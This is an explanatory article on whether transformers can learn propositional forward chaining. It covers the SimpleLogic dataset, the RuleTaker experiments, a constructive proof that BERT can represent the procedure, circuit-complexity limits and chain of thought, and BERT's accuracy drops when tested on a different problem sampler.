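# Can transformers learn propositional logic? SimpleLogic and the difference between solving a task and learning its rules

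## Propositional inference, forward chaining and the SimpleLogic problems

SimpleLogic is a set of small deduction problems, written in template English, for testing whether a neural network can learn to reason from examples. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on these problems. The transformer reached almost 100% accuracy on new problems from the same generator. It did far worse on problems from a different generator, even though the researchers had proved that a network of that size can represent a solution that is always correct.

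### Facts, rules and forward chaining

A proposition is a statement that is either true or false, such as "Alice is happy". Logicians write propositions as single letters because their content doesn't affect what follows from them. A fact is a proposition given as true in the problem. A definite clause is a rule of the form "if A1 and ... and An, then B", with no negation in its conditions or conclusion. Strictly, a fact is a definite clause with no conditions. The query is the proposition to be judged true or false.

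One small example will serve throughout:

- Facts: A; B.
- Rules: if A and B, then C; if C, then D; if E, then F.
- Queries: D; F.

Forward chaining answers such queries mechanically. It starts with a list of proved propositions that contains only the facts. In each round it finds every rule whose conditions are all on the list and adds the conclusions, and it stops when a round adds nothing new. Here the list starts as A, B. The first round adds C, because only the rule for C has all its conditions on the list. With C on the list, the second round adds D. The third round adds nothing, because the remaining rule requires E, which is neither a fact nor the conclusion of any rule. The final list includes D but not F, so the answer to the query D is "true" and the answer to F is "false".

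SimpleLogic labels F false because, by convention, it treats anything that the facts and rules cannot prove as false. Logicians call this the closed-world assumption. Nothing in the example rules F out, since E and F could both be true without contradicting any fact or rule. People make the same assumption when they conclude that no train leaves at three because the timetable doesn't list one.

Reasoning depth is the length of the inference chain a query requires. For a true query, it is the number of chained steps in the shallowest proof, so A has depth 0, C has depth 1 and D has depth 2. A false query has no proof, so Zhang and colleagues define its depth by failed attempts to prove it. They work backwards from the query through the rules, find the depth of the shallowest failing branch in each attempted proof, and take the largest of these depths. The only attempt to prove F goes back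 to E and fails there, so F has depth 1. With an extra rule "if G, then E", the attempt would reach G before failing, and the depth would be 2. Adding the rule "if H, then F" as well would create a second attempt that fails after one step, and the depth would stay at 2.

Depth limits how many rounds forward chaining needs for a true query, but not for a false one. Forward chaining proves a true query of depth 2 in two rounds, but to be sure that a query is false, it has to run until the list stops growing. A program that stopped early and answered "false" to everything still unproved would nevertheless be right about every false query. It would be wrong only about true queries whose proofs need more rounds than it ran.

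### Why definite clauses are easy

Forward chaining involves no guessing and never retracts a conclusion. An efficient version keeps a counter for each rule of how many of its conditions are still unmet. When the program adds a proposition to the list, it lowers the counter of every rule that has this proposition as a condition. When a counter reaches zero, the program adds that rule's conclusion. It lowers a counter at most once for each condition in the problem, so the running time grows in proportion to the length of the problem, which is called linear time.

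Full propositional logic also allows "not" and unrestricted "or", so keeping a list of known facts is no longer enough. From "A or B", a reasoner can add neither A nor B to the list. It has to follow up both cases, and cases multiply, since *n* propositions allow 2^*n* assignments of true and false. Satisfiability asks whether at least one assignment makes a formula true. It is NP-complete, which means that a proposed assignment is quick to check and that every other problem with quickly checkable solutions can be translated into it. Entailment asks whether a conclusion holds under every assignment that makes the premises true. It is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for problems where a proposed counterexample is quick to check. Zhang and colleagues write that propositional reasoning in general is NP-complete, which is loose because asking whether a query follows from premises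 is a question of entailment.

If P ≠ NP, the standard and still unproved assumption, no algorithm solves either problem in polynomial time. It does not follow that they take exponential time. Many hardness results used to rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that 3-SAT (satisfiability for clauses of three variables or their negations) needs time 2^(*cn*) for some constant *c* > 0. In October 2026 an AI-discovered algorithm refuted it. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the new bound for *n* variables and *m* clauses of any fixed width:

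(*n* + *m*)^O(1) · 2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than *n*. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) point out in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that it is still *n*^(1−o(1)), so the algorithm is far from polynomial time.

SimpleLogic avoids this hardness, and its designers chose definite clauses for that reason. Guy Van den Broeck, one of the designers, described the set as "the easiest of reasoning problems" in his 2023 talk *AI can learn from data. But can it learn to reason?* Intractability therefore cannot explain a network's failure on these problems.

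### What a SimpleLogic problem contains

Zhang and colleagues call the propositions predicates and fix the following limits.

| Part of the problem | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Predicates | 5 to 30, drawn from a vocabulary of 150 adjectives |
| Facts | 1 up to the number of predicates |
| Rules | 0 up to four times the number of predicates, so never more than 120 |
| Conditions per rule | 1 to 3 |
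| Reasoning depth | 0 to 6 |

Every sentence follows a template. A fact reads "Alice is lonely", a rule reads "If lonely, then tame", and the query asks whether Alice has some attribute, such as being dull. The generator is just as likely to produce "If tame, then lonely", so knowing what the adjectives mean doesn't help. The templates also remove the variety of ordinary English, and each problem states everything needed to solve it.

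Zhang and colleagues print a sample problem with more than sixty rules and three facts: Alice is shiny, tender and lonely. The query, "dull", is true at depth 3 because lonely gives tame, tame gives friendly, and friendly gives dull. Forward chaining does not select rules by their relevance to the query, so its first round also proves "hypocritical" and "homely", and its second adds "helpless", "perfect" and "proud" alongside "friendly". Most of what it derives is useless for this query, and a solver has to find the three relevant rules among dozens of distractors.

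In another sample, Alice is frail and the query, "disgusted", is false. Forward chaining from "frail" reaches "helpless", "broad-minded", "impatient" and "long", then stops. It can't reach the other five adjectives in the problem (disgusted, blushing, frantic, fancy and gifted) because every rule that concludes one of them has another of them among its conditions. A backward search that doesn't check for cycles could go round these rules forever.

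The limits make the number of possible problems finite, but Van den Broeck estimates it at about 10^360. Any training set can contain only a tiny fraction of them, so a network cannot succeed by memorizing the answers.

### Encoders that classify and decoders that write

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer first applies attention, which gives each position a weighted mixture of information from other positions, using weights that the network computes from the vectors. A small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Training adjusts the numbers that govern these operations, called parameters, step by step to reduce the error on examples. Nobody programs forward chaining into them.

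BERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2018, is an encoder. Each position can attend to all the others, before and after it, so the network processes the whole problem at once. For a true-or-false task, a small classifier computes the answer from the final vector of a special token at the start of the input. BERT-base, the version that Zhang and colleagues trained, has 12 layers, and any inference it performs must happen in a single pass through them.

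A decoder generates text by predicting the next token, adding it to the text and repeating the process, with each position attending only to earlier ones. It can therefore answer directly, or first write out intermediate steps and use them as further input. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) and *To See the Unseen* (2026) both describe ten-layer decoders trained on SimpleLogic-type problems with the forward-chaining steps written out, and *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025) uses SimpleLogic to compare encoders and decoders. The same model can perform much better when it writes out its steps than when it answers directly. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports that open models of about 30 billion parameters fell to chance on one type of SimpleLogic problem from depth 2 onwards when they answered directly, while Qwen 3, a model of that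 size, stayed above 90% when it wrote out its steps.

### The RuleTaker experiments of 2020

The hope that a machine could reason with rules written in something like plain language goes back at least to John McCarthy's Advice Taker of 1959. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) of the Allen Institute for AI pursued it in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*. They generated logic problems, rendered them in simple English and trained a transformer on the English alone, without translating it into formal logic.

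Clark and colleagues used shorter problems than SimpleLogic's, but in richer language. Each set had at most 16 facts and 9 rules. Some facts described relations ("The cat chases the dog"), rules could use the word "someone", and half the sets contained "not". For each set, a program derived everything that followed, then picked questions from the proved and unproved statements, with equal numbers of true and false answers. Clark and colleagues built five datasets of 100,000 examples each, with maximum depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5, and trained RoBERTa-large, an encoder of the BERT family, to answer true or false. They called the trained models RuleTakers.

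RoBERTa scored about 99% on new problems of the kind it was trained on. The model trained on depths up to 3 scored 97.6% on questions of depth 5, but the one trained only up to depth 2 scored 71.1% at depth 3. Clark and colleagues also tested the models, without further training, on rules written by people. These tests were two wordings of a classic puzzle about which birds can fly and four descriptions of electrical circuits. The model trained on the deepest questions scored above 90% on all but one of the six. Clark and colleagues traced most of its errors on that one to a kind of false question that their generator had hardly ever produced, and they warned of "unanticipated blind-spots" even after varied training.

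Their most telling test removed single sentences. If every proof of a true statement uses a certain sentence, deleting that sentence makes the statement false, so the model's answer should change to "false". It did so 81% of the time, but in 3,895 of about 20,500 cases the model still answered "true". Deleting an irrelevant sentence left the answer unchanged more than 99% of the time, so the model was quite sensitive to the structure of the proofs. Still, a theorem prover would have changed its answer every time a necessary sentence was deleted, and the edited problems differed from the test problems by only one missing sentence.

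The researchers also tested the role of pretraining by replacing each word in a dataset with a random word, the same one each time, and training RoBERTa on the result. The logic was unchanged, but accuracy fell from 99.3% to 83.3%. This suggests that familiarity with English made the task much easier to learn. It doesn't show that the model relied on the meaning of the adjectives, because the substitution also replaced words like "if" and "then".

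Clark and colleagues called their models limited "soft theorem provers" and presented the work as the first demonstration that this kind of reasoning over language is learnable. They expressly left open whether the transformer was "reasoning", and claimed only that it could reliably reproduce the input-output behaviour of a formal reasoner. Zhang and colleagues later cited the work as a claim that neural models can learn to emulate the correct reasoning function. They built SimpleLogic to test that claim, which is slightly stronger than the original wording.

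### Representing, scoring and learning

Much of the confusion about such results comes from conflating three questions: whether the model can represent the procedure, whether it scores well, and whether it learned the procedure. The first is about capacity, which means that some setting of the parameters computes the correct function, even if training never finds it. A proof can settle this question without any training. The second is about in-distribution accuracy. An ordinary test set measures this as the share of correct answers on new problems generated in the same way as the training problems.

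Neither answer shows whether the model learned the procedure, as the small example illustrates. Suppose a program answers "true" if the query is a fact, or if some rule concludes it and all the conditions of that rule appear elsewhere as facts or conclusions. The program gets both queries right. It answers "true" for D because D depends on C, which is the conclusion of a rule. It answers "false" for F because F depends on E, which is neither a fact nor a conclusion. If we delete the fact B, C no longer follows and D is false, but the program still answers "true" because C is still the conclusion of a rule. It would score very well on a test set where such broken chains are rare. It is not known whether RoBERTa used anything like this shortcut, though the shortcut would produce the kind of failures RoBERTa showed after a sentence was removed.

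Forward chaining gives the same answer to a problem whichever program generated it. A model that had learned to apply it to every SimpleLogic problem would therefore stay just as accurate when the generator changed. BERT's accuracy dropped, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that it had not learned to reason. The drop does rule out a procedure that is correct on every problem, but BERT may still have learned a partly correct one, such as a method that works for proofs of two or three steps and fails on longer ones.

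## Proofs that a transformer can represent forward chaining

Zhang and colleagues proved that BERT has the capacity to solve SimpleLogic problems, so a lack of capacity cannot explain a failure to learn the procedure. They showed (Theorem 1) that a BERT with *n* layers has some set of parameters that correctly solves every SimpleLogic problem requiring at most *n* − 2 steps of inference. BERT-base has 12 layers, enough for ten steps. SimpleLogic problems need at most six, which would take only eight layers.

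The researchers proved the theorem by constructing a transformer with hand-chosen parameters. Its first layer converts the text into rules in a fixed numerical format. Each later layer carries out one round of forward chaining, and the last one also delivers the result to the special token at the start of the input, where the answer is needed. All layers after the first have the same parameters because they do the same job.

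### Storing rules as vectors

Each position in BERT-base holds a vector of 768 numbers. The construction uses 256 of them, divided into four slots of 64. Three slots hold the conditions of a rule and the fourth holds its conclusion. Within a slot, the first 63 numbers identify a predicate and the last records its truth value, which is 1 if the network has proved the predicate and 0 otherwise.

The identifying numbers contain the predicate's signature, a random vector of length 1 in 60 dimensions. The network compares two signatures by taking their dot product, multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. The dot product of a signature with itself is 1. Zhang and colleagues redrew the random vectors until every pair of different signatures had a dot product below 0.5, which took at most 200 attempts. Only 60 vectors can be at right angles to one another in 60 dimensions, and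 SimpleLogic has 150 adjectives, so some pairs must have nonzero dot products, which the rest of the construction tolerates.

The parsing layer writes everything in the problem as a rule of this format:

- A rule with fewer than three conditions gets dummy conditions that are always true, so "if C, then D" becomes "C, True, True → D". The vector sits at the separator after the rule.
- The fact A becomes "True → A", at the separator after the fact.
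- The query D becomes "D → D", at the special token at the start of the input.
- Every condition in a rule also gets a dummy rule that can never apply, such as "False → E". This vector sits at the word for the condition itself.

The written proof specifies what the parsing layer must produce, and Zhang and colleagues leave its exact parameters to their code.

### One round of inference in one layer

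Attention first fetches the current truth value of every condition. The feed-forward network then determines whether each rule fires, meaning that its conclusion becomes true.

A transformer layer runs several attention mechanisms, called heads, side by side. The construction needs three, one for each condition slot. A head compares the condition in its slot with the conclusion stored at every position, and gives each position a score:

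score = β × (signature of condition · signature of conclusion + ¼ × truth value of conclusion)

Here β is a large constant. When the conclusion is the same predicate, the score is 5β/4 if the network has proved it and β if it hasn't. A different predicate scores less than 3β/4, even if it is true. Softmax, which turns scores into weights that add up to 1, then puts nearly all the weight on the highest score. The head therefore fetches a value close to 1 if any fact or rule has established the condition, and close to 0 otherwise.

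Zhang and colleagues show that with β above 300 ln 10, about 691, the fetched value lies between 0.8 and 1 for a proved condition and between 0 and 0.2 for an unproved one. These margins are generous. Even after attention divides scores by the square root of the slot size, here 8, the best matches lead all other positions by more than 21, so after softmax each of those positions gets less than a billionth of the weight of a best match.

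The "False → E" rules cover conditions that nothing in the problem can prove, such as E in the running example. The attention weights must still add up to 1, so without a match the head would put its weight on the predicate whose signature most resembled E's. If that predicate were true, the network would treat E as proved. The dummy rule supplies a matching position whose value is always 0.

Once the three values are in place, the feed-forward network adds them to get a sum *S* and computes the new truth value of the conclusion:

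10 × [ReLU(*S* − 2.3) − ReLU(*S* − 2.4)]

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

| Conditions | Fetched values | *S* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three true, exact values | 1, 1, 1 | 3.0 | 10 × (0.7 − 0.6) = 1 |
| Three true, lowest values | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 2.4 | 10 × (0.1 − 0) = 1 |
| Two true, one false, highest values | 1, 1, 0.2 | 2.2 | 10 × (0 − 0) = 0 |

The output rises from 0 to 1 as *S* goes from 2.3 to 2.4, but *S* never falls strictly between those numbers. Fetched values of 0.8 and 0.97 both produce an output of exactly 1, so small errors don't build up from layer to layer. The layer also resets the condition values to 0 so that the next layer can fetch new ones.

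### The running example, layer by layer

If the query is D and the parsing layer has already marked the facts A and B as true, the truth values of the conclusions change as follows.

| Stored rule | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 | After layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True → A; True → B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B → C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C → D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E → F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
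| D → D (the query) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In layer 2, the rule for C fetches 1 for A and 1 for B. The dummy condition adds another 1, so *S* is about 3 and the rule fires. The rule for D fetches 0 for C, which leaves *S* at about 2, so it doesn't fire until layer 3. The query's vector can't fetch the value of D until layer 4. A proof of depth 2 therefore takes four layers: one to parse the text, two to infer, and one to bring the answer to the start of the input. This is why the theorem has "*n* − 2". In a 12-layer network, the other eight layers change nothing. With F as the query, the vector "F → F" stays at 0 throughout and the answer is "false".

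The network answers "false" to any query it hasn't proved by its last layer. Like any forward-chaining program that stops early, it errs only on true queries, in this case those that need more than *n* − 2 steps.

Zhang and colleagues also built the 12-layer version in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. In their test, it solved every problem up to depth 10 using only a small proportion of BERT's parameters. The proof is still needed because a test can cover only a small fraction of the possible problems. The test is useful too, because the written proof doesn't mention layer normalization, an operation in BERT that rescales vectors. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, warn that this operation can drastically change what a transformer can express, depending on how one models it. Zhang and colleagues say their program follows the exact architecture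 of BERT-base, so it should include layer normalization.

The construction depends on BERT being an encoder. A rule may come before the facts it needs, and the answer appears at the first token, so information has to move from later positions to earlier ones, which is impossible in a decoder. A different construction might work for a decoder that answers directly, but this proof doesn't provide one.

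### Why a fixed number of layers cannot cover every depth

The construction can handle a larger vocabulary with longer signatures, and a longer text with a larger β. But the number of layers limits how many reasoning steps it can perform, so the hand-built BERT fails on a true query that needs 11 steps.

For some problems, a construction could do several steps of inference per layer. If every rule has a single condition, inference amounts to following arrows from one proposition to the next. A parallel algorithm can join single arrows into two-step connections, then join those into four-step connections, so that ten rounds cover 1,024 steps. This method doesn't carry over to rules with several conditions, where a conclusion depends on several chains at once, and complexity theory gives a reason to think that no other shortcut will work for them.

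The argument compares transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least *k* of its inputs are 1. A rule with three conditions works like a threshold gate with *k* = 3. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve with constant depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input size.

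Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if its numbers have on the order of log *n* bits for an input of *n* tokens, which is enough precision to point to any position in the text. Such proofs work because a threshold circuit of constant depth can do the arithmetic of one layer, and a fixed number of these circuits stacked together still has constant depth. The paper also showed that the circuits are uniform, which means that a single program with very little memory can generate the circuit for every input length. Without that condition, a family of circuits could solve problems that no algorithm can solve, so a comparison with ordinary algorithms would mean little. Chiang's *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the limit to precision far beyond anything practical.

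Inference with definite clauses appears to lie outside TC⁰ because it is P-complete. P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, and a problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it using very little memory. Merrill and Sabharwal state their result for the satisfiability of Horn clauses, which are definite clauses plus constraints of the form "A1, ..., An are not all true". Definite-clause inference is just as hard, because we can rewrite each constraint as a rule that concludes a new proposition, "contradiction", and then ask whether "contradiction" follows.

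Circuits also show where the difficulty comes from. "If A and B, then C" behaves like an AND gate, and the pair "if A, then C" and "if B, then C" behaves like an OR gate. Definite clauses can therefore describe circuits of AND and OR gates of any depth, and a transformer that solved all definite-clause problems in a fixed number of layers could evaluate all of these circuits.

If TC⁰ and P differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and this precision can solve definite-clause problems of every size. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute this limit to the way transformers process all positions in parallel, which makes training at a massive scale efficient but also keeps the computation shallow. They speculate that any equally parallel architecture will face similar limits.

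They also stress that the result is asymptotic, meaning that it concerns inputs that grow without bound and leaves open what a transformer can do with small ones. SimpleLogic problems are small, and the hand-built BERT solves all of them, so the limit can't explain why the trained BERT failed. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* cites the limit for problems like those in SimpleLogic and reports that trained models still needed written steps at depths beyond those in training. The theorem doesn't imply this experimental finding, because the tests went no deeper than 12.

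### Whether TC⁰ differs from P

Nobody has proved that the two classes differ, and Kolaitis and Sengupta's August 2026 survey lists the question as open. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis two months later showed that a standard assumption in this field can be false, but it did not bear on whether the two classes differ.

The results of November 2026 also leave the question open. Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP about computing polynomials by addition and multiplication. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called it the year's most important result in computational complexity so far, but added that it provides no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* covers a proof by an OpenAI model about general Boolean circuits.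 The proof implies that such a circuit needs at least *n*(log *n*)^*a* gates, for some constant *a* > 0, to check a list for duplicates. Earlier bounds for comparable problems were only linear. But showing that a problem is outside TC⁰ would usually mean proving that constant-depth circuits for it need more than polynomially many gates, and *n*(log *n*)^*a* is far below that.

Such a separation exists for a harder problem. Merrill and Sabharwal note that Eric Allender proved in 1999 that TC⁰ circuits cannot compute the permanent, a matrix function similar to the determinant. His proof uses a stricter definition of uniformity than theirs. The permanent is probably much harder than anything in P, so the proof doesn't settle the case of definite clauses.

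According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, transformers of this precision can solve every problem in TC⁰ if the length of their vectors may grow polynomially with the input. If TC⁰ turned out to equal P, a fixed number of layers would therefore be enough for definite-clause proofs of any depth, though the vectors would be very long.

### How written steps lift the limit

Merrill and Sabharwal's limit applies to a transformer that answers in a single pass, but not to a decoder that writes intermediate steps and uses them as input. Each new token passes through all the layers, so the number of operations the model can perform in sequence grows with the length of the text it writes.

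In the running example, a decoder could write "C" in one pass and "D" in a later one. By the later pass, C is in the text like a given fact, so the model needs only the rule "if C, then D" to derive D. Each step requires at most one inference, however deep the proof is. A full reasoning trace needs at most one entry for each proposition, because forward chaining never has to prove anything twice.

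How much a transformer gains from chain of thought depends on how many steps it may write. Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) established many of these results, and Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the current ones for transformers with a fixed number of layers and about log *n* bits of precision.

| Written steps for an input of length *n* | Problems the transformer can solve |
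|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About *n* | Only problems solvable in time proportional to *n*² |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

The proofs for the last two rows use idealized attention that spreads its weight evenly over the highest-scoring positions. The last row covers definite-clause inference of any depth because that problem is in P. The second row shows that a few written steps add little. Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that many sequential reasoning problems may need a number of steps proportional to the length of the input.

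*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows more concretely that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate any circuit of *T* gates if it writes *T* steps, for any *T* that grows polynomially with the input. This holds even if the precision of its numbers stays constant. Since definite clauses can describe circuits, using one step per gate matches the way a written trace handles one inference at a time.

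A transformer can also take more sequential steps without writing text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses looped transformers, which pass their vectors through the same layers repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues' construction would suit such a loop because its reasoning layers are identical. Repeating one of them until no truth value changes would perform forward chaining without a fixed limit on depth.

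### What an existence proof establishes

Theorem 1 shows that a lack of capacity cannot have caused the trained BERT to fail on problems from a different generator, because a hand-built network with the same architecture makes no errors on them. The theorem also answers the broader objection that a network of continuous numbers is unsuited to exact logical rules, since such a network can follow them exactly with suitable parameters.

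Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that they prove only that suitable parameters exist and leave learning to their experiments. The hand-built solution uses chosen signatures, a very large β and a sharp threshold. The theorem gives no reason to expect gradient descent, the standard step-by-step training method, to arrive at this arrangement or an equivalent one. BERT can also represent many other functions, including some that agree with forward chaining on nearly all the training problems but differ from it elsewhere.

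If no setting of a transformer's parameters computes a function, no amount of data or training will produce one that does. In their work on transformers that write out intermediate steps, Merrill and Sabharwal note that their upper bounds therefore limit what a transformer can learn, but their proofs of what it can compute don't imply that it will learn to use those steps effectively. Further training can even destroy a correct solution that a network starts with.

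## Training on one way of sampling problems and testing on another

Theorem 1 does not establish what BERT learns from examples. That depends on how the examples are drawn from the roughly 10^360 possible problems. Zhang and colleagues wrote two samplers that draw problems in different ways. They trained one BERT model on problems from each sampler and tested both models on problems from both samplers.

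### Why uniform sampling is useless

Zhang and colleagues decided against giving every possible problem the same probability because over 99.99% of the problems would then have 30 predicates and 120 rules, the maximum of each.

A uniform sample would give a model almost no short problems to train on, because long problems are far more numerous. Thirty predicates allow 122,670 different rules with one to three conditions and a conclusion that isn't among them. Each rule added to a list multiplies the number of possible problems by 122,670, so problems with 120 rules vastly outnumber those with 119. Problems with 29 predicates are rarer still, because they can have at most 116 rules. Almost nine in ten of the possible rules also have three conditions, because there are far more ways to choose three conditions than one or two.

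### Drawing the rules first or the answers first

Rule-Priority (RP) first fixes the size of a problem, then fills in the content, and works out the answer last. When it samples a number from a range, every value is equally likely.

1. Choose the number of predicates, from 5 to 30, and draw that many adjectives from the vocabulary.
2. Choose the number of facts and the number of rules within the permitted limits.
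3. For each rule, choose whether it has one, two or three conditions. Draw the conditions at random, then a conclusion that isn't among them.
4. Draw the facts and the query at random.
5. Run forward chaining to find the answer.

Label-Priority (LP) works in the opposite direction. It decides which predicates are true and then looks for facts and rules that fit.

1. Choose the numbers of predicates and rules, and draw the adjectives.
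2. Divide the predicates into layers. The number of layers can be anything from one to half the number of predicates.
3. Label each predicate true or false at random.
4. Give every predicate above the bottom layer a rule that concludes it. Take the conditions from the layer just below, using only predicates with the same label.
5. Add random rules up to the chosen number, but discard any rule that has only true conditions and a false conclusion.
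6. Make the true predicates in the bottom layer the facts. Draw a query at random and look up its label.

Forward chaining would give the same labels. A true predicate above the bottom layer follows from true predicates one layer down, and so ultimately from the facts. A false predicate can't be derived, because every rule that concludes it has at least one false condition. The layers are meant to produce long proofs, as *RobustLR* (2022) explains for its own modified version of LP.

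Both samplers can generate the running example. RP could draw its two facts and three rules by chance. LP could put A, B and E in the bottom layer, C and F in the middle and D at the top, with E and F labelled false. The rule for C uses A and B, the rule for D uses C, and the rule for F uses E. If LP added more rules, it would accept "if E, then C" but discard "if C, then F", because C is true and F is false.

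The sample problem about frail Alice came from LP, so none of its 36 rules lets you derive a false adjective from true ones alone.

For each sampler, Zhang and colleagues collected equal numbers of problems at every depth from 0 to 6. Their 2022 preprint reports 80,000 problems per depth, or 560,000 per sampler. The 2023 conference version reports 40,000 per depth, or 280,000 per sampler, but the same accuracy figures. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024) also give 280,000 per sampler in *Reasoning in Transformers*. Training BERT-base for 20 passes through the training problems took less than two days on four graphics cards.

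### What BERT scored

The table shows the accuracy in percent at each reasoning depth. Each column heading lists the training sampler before the arrow and the test sampler after it. LP* is a variant of LP, and "both" is a mixture of RP and LP.

| Depth | RP → RP | RP → LP | LP → LP | LP → RP | Both → both | Both → LP* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 98.1 |
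| 1 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 66.9 | 99.9 | 97.2 |
| 2 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 53.0 | 99.8 | 92.5 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 99.9 | 54.2 | 99.4 | 80.3 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 90.4 | 99.7 | 59.5 | 98.8 | 65.8 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 75.0 | 99.7 | 65.6 | 98.1 | 55.6 |
| 6 | 95.5 | 57.3 | 99.0 | 69.2 | 95.6 | 55.2 |

Accuracy never fell below 95% when a model was tested on problems sampled the same way as its training problems. The RP-trained model also did well on shallow LP problems, but at depth 6 it scored 95.5% on RP and only 57.3% on LP. The LP-trained model did poorly on RP problems at a much shallower depth. At depth 2 it scored 99.9% on LP and 53.0% on RP.

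Its accuracy on RP then seems to recover, reaching 69.2% at depth 6. This probably reflects the mix of true and false answers more than reasoning. According to Enström and colleagues, about 80% of RP queries at depth 0 are true, but only 24% at depth 6. A program that always answered "false" would therefore score 76% at depth 6, better than BERT did. At depth 2, where about 65% of the queries are true, a program that always answered "true" would also have beaten BERT.

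To test whether a model just needs to see problems from both samplers, Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on a mixture of RP and LP. It again did almost perfectly on new problems from the mixture. They then made LP*, a slightly adjusted version of LP that produces more alternative proofs on average. On LP*, accuracy at depth 6 dropped from 95.6% to 55.2%. Extra proofs don't affect the accuracy of forward chaining, because it needs only one.

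In the conference version, Zhang and colleagues report a similar failure in T5, a Google model that combines an encoder with a decoder. Like BERT, T5 was almost perfect on problems from its training sampler but failed badly on others.

### The replication

Enström and colleagues trained BERT on each dataset again, with the same settings and random seeds. The averages below cover all seven depths.

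| Trained on | Tested on | Average, original | Average, replication | Depth 6, original | Depth 6, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP | RP | 98.6 | 98.5 | 95.5 | 95.9 |
| RP | LP | 88.2 | 84.7 | 57.3 | 50.0 |
| LP | LP | 99.7 | 98.6 | 99.0 | 95.4 |
| LP | RP | 66.5 | 75.0 | 69.2 | 69.9 |

The text of the replication gives 86.7% for the RP-trained model on LP, but the figures for the individual depths support the 84.7% in its table. With either figure, the replication confirms the original result that both models did far better on problems from the sampler they were trained on than on problems from the other.

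The exact scores were less consistent between the two experiments. On RP problems of depth 1, the LP-trained model scored 66.9% in the original experiment and 92.5% in the replication, although it scored 100.0% and 99.8% on LP problems of the same depth. Enström and colleagues attribute such differences to hardware and software, which can change the course of training even when the settings are identical. The training problems evidently did little to determine how BERT would perform on problems sampled differently.

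### What the drop in accuracy proves

The correct answer to a problem doesn't depend on which sampler drew it, so the drop in accuracy shows, as Zhang and colleagues infer, that BERT has not learned the full procedure. The errors on RP alone would show this, since the RP-trained model got 4.5% of RP problems wrong at depth 6 and a procedure that is always correct makes no errors. Testing on LP also shows that the errors depend heavily on the kind of problem. If BERT were running forward chaining and occasionally slipping at random, as a person does in long division, its error rate would be about the same under both samplers. Instead, the error rate at depth 6 rose to 42.7% on LP.

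### Full support is not even coverage

Models often fail on data unlike their training data, and people don't usually find this paradoxical. A model trained on news articles may do badly on medical notes because it has never seen any. Zhang and colleagues argue that SimpleLogic is different because the set of problems is closed, the correct function stays the same, and each sampler has full support, meaning it gives every problem a probability above zero.

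But a probability above zero can still be so small that a problem never turns up. Suppose RP draws a problem with 30 predicates, 8 facts and 120 rules. For a given set of 15 predicates to be the ones left unproved, none of the 120 rules can have its conclusion in the set and all its conditions outside it. A random rule meets this requirement with a probability of about 0.85, so all 120 meet it with a probability of about 0.85^120, or 3 in a billion. There are 170,544 ways to choose the 15 from the 22 predicates that aren't facts, so the chance that exactly 15 remain unproved is below 1 in 1,700. LP routinely produces such problems, because it labels about half the predicates false however many rules there are and discards the rules that contradict those labels.

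In the other direction, the claim of full support appears to be wrong. If the second rule of the running example is changed to "if A and C, then D", D is still true at depth 2 and RP can draw the problem, but the LP algorithm that Zhang and colleagues print cannot. Because D is not a fact, LP must place it above the bottom layer and give it a rule whose conditions all come from the layer just below. The conditions of D's only rule, A and C, cannot share a layer, because A is a fact and belongs to the bottom layer, while C is not a fact and must be higher up.

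Unless the code differs from the printed algorithm, the LP training data contained no query whose proof had to combine a given fact with a derived conclusion in one step. Such queries first occur at depth 2, so they may account for part of the drop to 53.0%, but not for the 66.9% at depth 1. Training on RP and testing on LP gives a result that is easier to interpret, because RP can produce every problem.

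Uneven coverage does affect what transformers learn. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes small transformers trained to find the next step on a path through a network of arrows. This is the same task as finding the next step of a proof when every rule has a single condition. With a simple random sampler, the share of problems fell exponentially with the number of steps the model had to look ahead. The model trained on this sampler had low accuracy even on five-step problems, some of which it had seen in training. A model with the same design, trained on a sampler that made all search lengths equally common and simple shortcuts useless, performed almost perfectly on all three samplers in the study.

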